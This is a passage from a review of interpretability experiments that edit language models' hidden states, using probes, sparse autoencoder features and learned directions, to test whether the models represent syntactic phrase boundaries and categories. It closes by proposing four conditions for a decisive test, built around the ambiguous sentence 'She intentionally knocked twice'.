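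In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used distance and depth probes to edit hidden states so that the probes would decode a different tree for the same ambiguous sentence. With a three-layer distance probe, editing towards a tree that implied a plural made the model more likely to predict plural words. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such effects were not robust across models or probes. Where they occur, they connect a dependency probe to the model's behaviour, but the edits specify only links between words.

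### Moving the end of a clause

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, edited clause boundaries in Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model. They used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader toward one structure and then turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Pythia-70m gives the comma a higher probability than "was".

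Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To move the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed", they set the clause-end features to 2 at "signed" and to 0 at "bill", where they also turned the subject features on and the object features off. The model then preferred "was". They made the opposite kind of change to "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be a noun phrase or the start of a clause, and again reversed the preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case.

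This comes close to editing a phrase's boundary, and in the second example its category, without changing the words. But editing the same number of features doesn't guarantee edits of the same size, since turning off an already inactive feature changes nothing. Hanna and Mueller changed the nouns' grammatical functions along with the boundary, and the two readings in each pair have different dependency trees.

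Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. Gemma-2-2b answered 71 to 83% of comprehension questions about such sentences correctly, but the features that mattered for its answers hardly overlapped with those that had guided its next-word predictions. Editing the features used for next-word prediction barely changed the answers.

### Edits in newer models

The most careful control for word order comes from McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS-20B. They compared two changes that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

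- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian"

If the model represented only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In eight such comparisons, the matching edits succeeded 94 to 100% of the time. Edits swapped between the two sentences succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% in some with relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore uses sentence structure as well as word order. However, the edit changes which noun "popular" modifies, which is a link between two words.

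Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, let the model's output determine the edit. For a pair such as "I know that she saw" and "I know what she saw", they learned a single direction $a$ and swapped only that component of the hidden state:

$$b' = b + (a \cdot s - a \cdot b)\,a$$

Here $b$ is the original hidden state and $s$ is the one from the other sentence. In the sentence with "that", "saw" still needs an object, so the model should predict a word like "the". In the sentence with "what", "what" is already the object, so a full stop can follow "saw". Training adjusted $a$ so that the swap would also exchange these predictions.

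They studied this construction and two kinds of agreement in four models and up to 15 languages. Directions learned in one language affected predictions in others significantly more than in the controls, one of which replaced the right continuations with unrelated words. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. So one direction can control whether a model expects an object next in the clause, but the edit doesn't change a phrase's category or boundary.

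Another edit, in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), changed how strongly a verb favours certain structures after it, and the model's structural preferences shifted accordingly. A model could represent this property of the verb without representing the phrases themselves.

### What would a decisive test need?

A test of whether a model uses a non-terminal should meet four conditions:

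1. The edit changes a phrase's boundary or category while the words stay fixed.
2. The grammar predicts a specific change in the output before anyone runs the experiment.
3. A control edit of the same size, at the same tokens and layers, doesn't produce that change.
4. The dependency tree is the same before and after the edit.

For the third condition, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which is not about syntax, offers a simple method. It draws a random direction and rescales it to the length of the real edit. It also applies real edits to inputs that they shouldn't affect. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits made 21% of previously correct answers wrong. A random direction is a fairly weak control, because it may not affect anything the model uses. An edit of equal length for a different grammatical distinction would be a stronger control.

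The experiment on relative clauses comes closest to meeting the first three conditions. None of these experiments meets the fourth, so their results are all compatible with a model that represents only words and the links between them.

"She intentionally knocked twice" could meet all four, because its two readings group the words differently but share a dependency tree. If she meant to knock two times, the sentence could continue "because the signal was two knocks". If she knocked on purpose on two occasions, "once in May and once in June" fits better. Using sentences with other verbs and adverbs, each preceded by a sentence that makes the reading clear, a researcher could learn the direction that separates the two readings. Pushing the hidden states for "She intentionally knocked twice" along that direction should make one continuation more likely and the other less likely.

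The direction might encode what the speaker means rather than how the words group together, so it should also work on a different construction, such as "typical French house", where "French house" may or may not form a unit. The edit should cover every token from "twice" onward, because McCoy and colleagues found that structural edits often failed when they changed only the words directly involved. Otherwise, a negative result might only mean that the model could still get the original grouping from another token.
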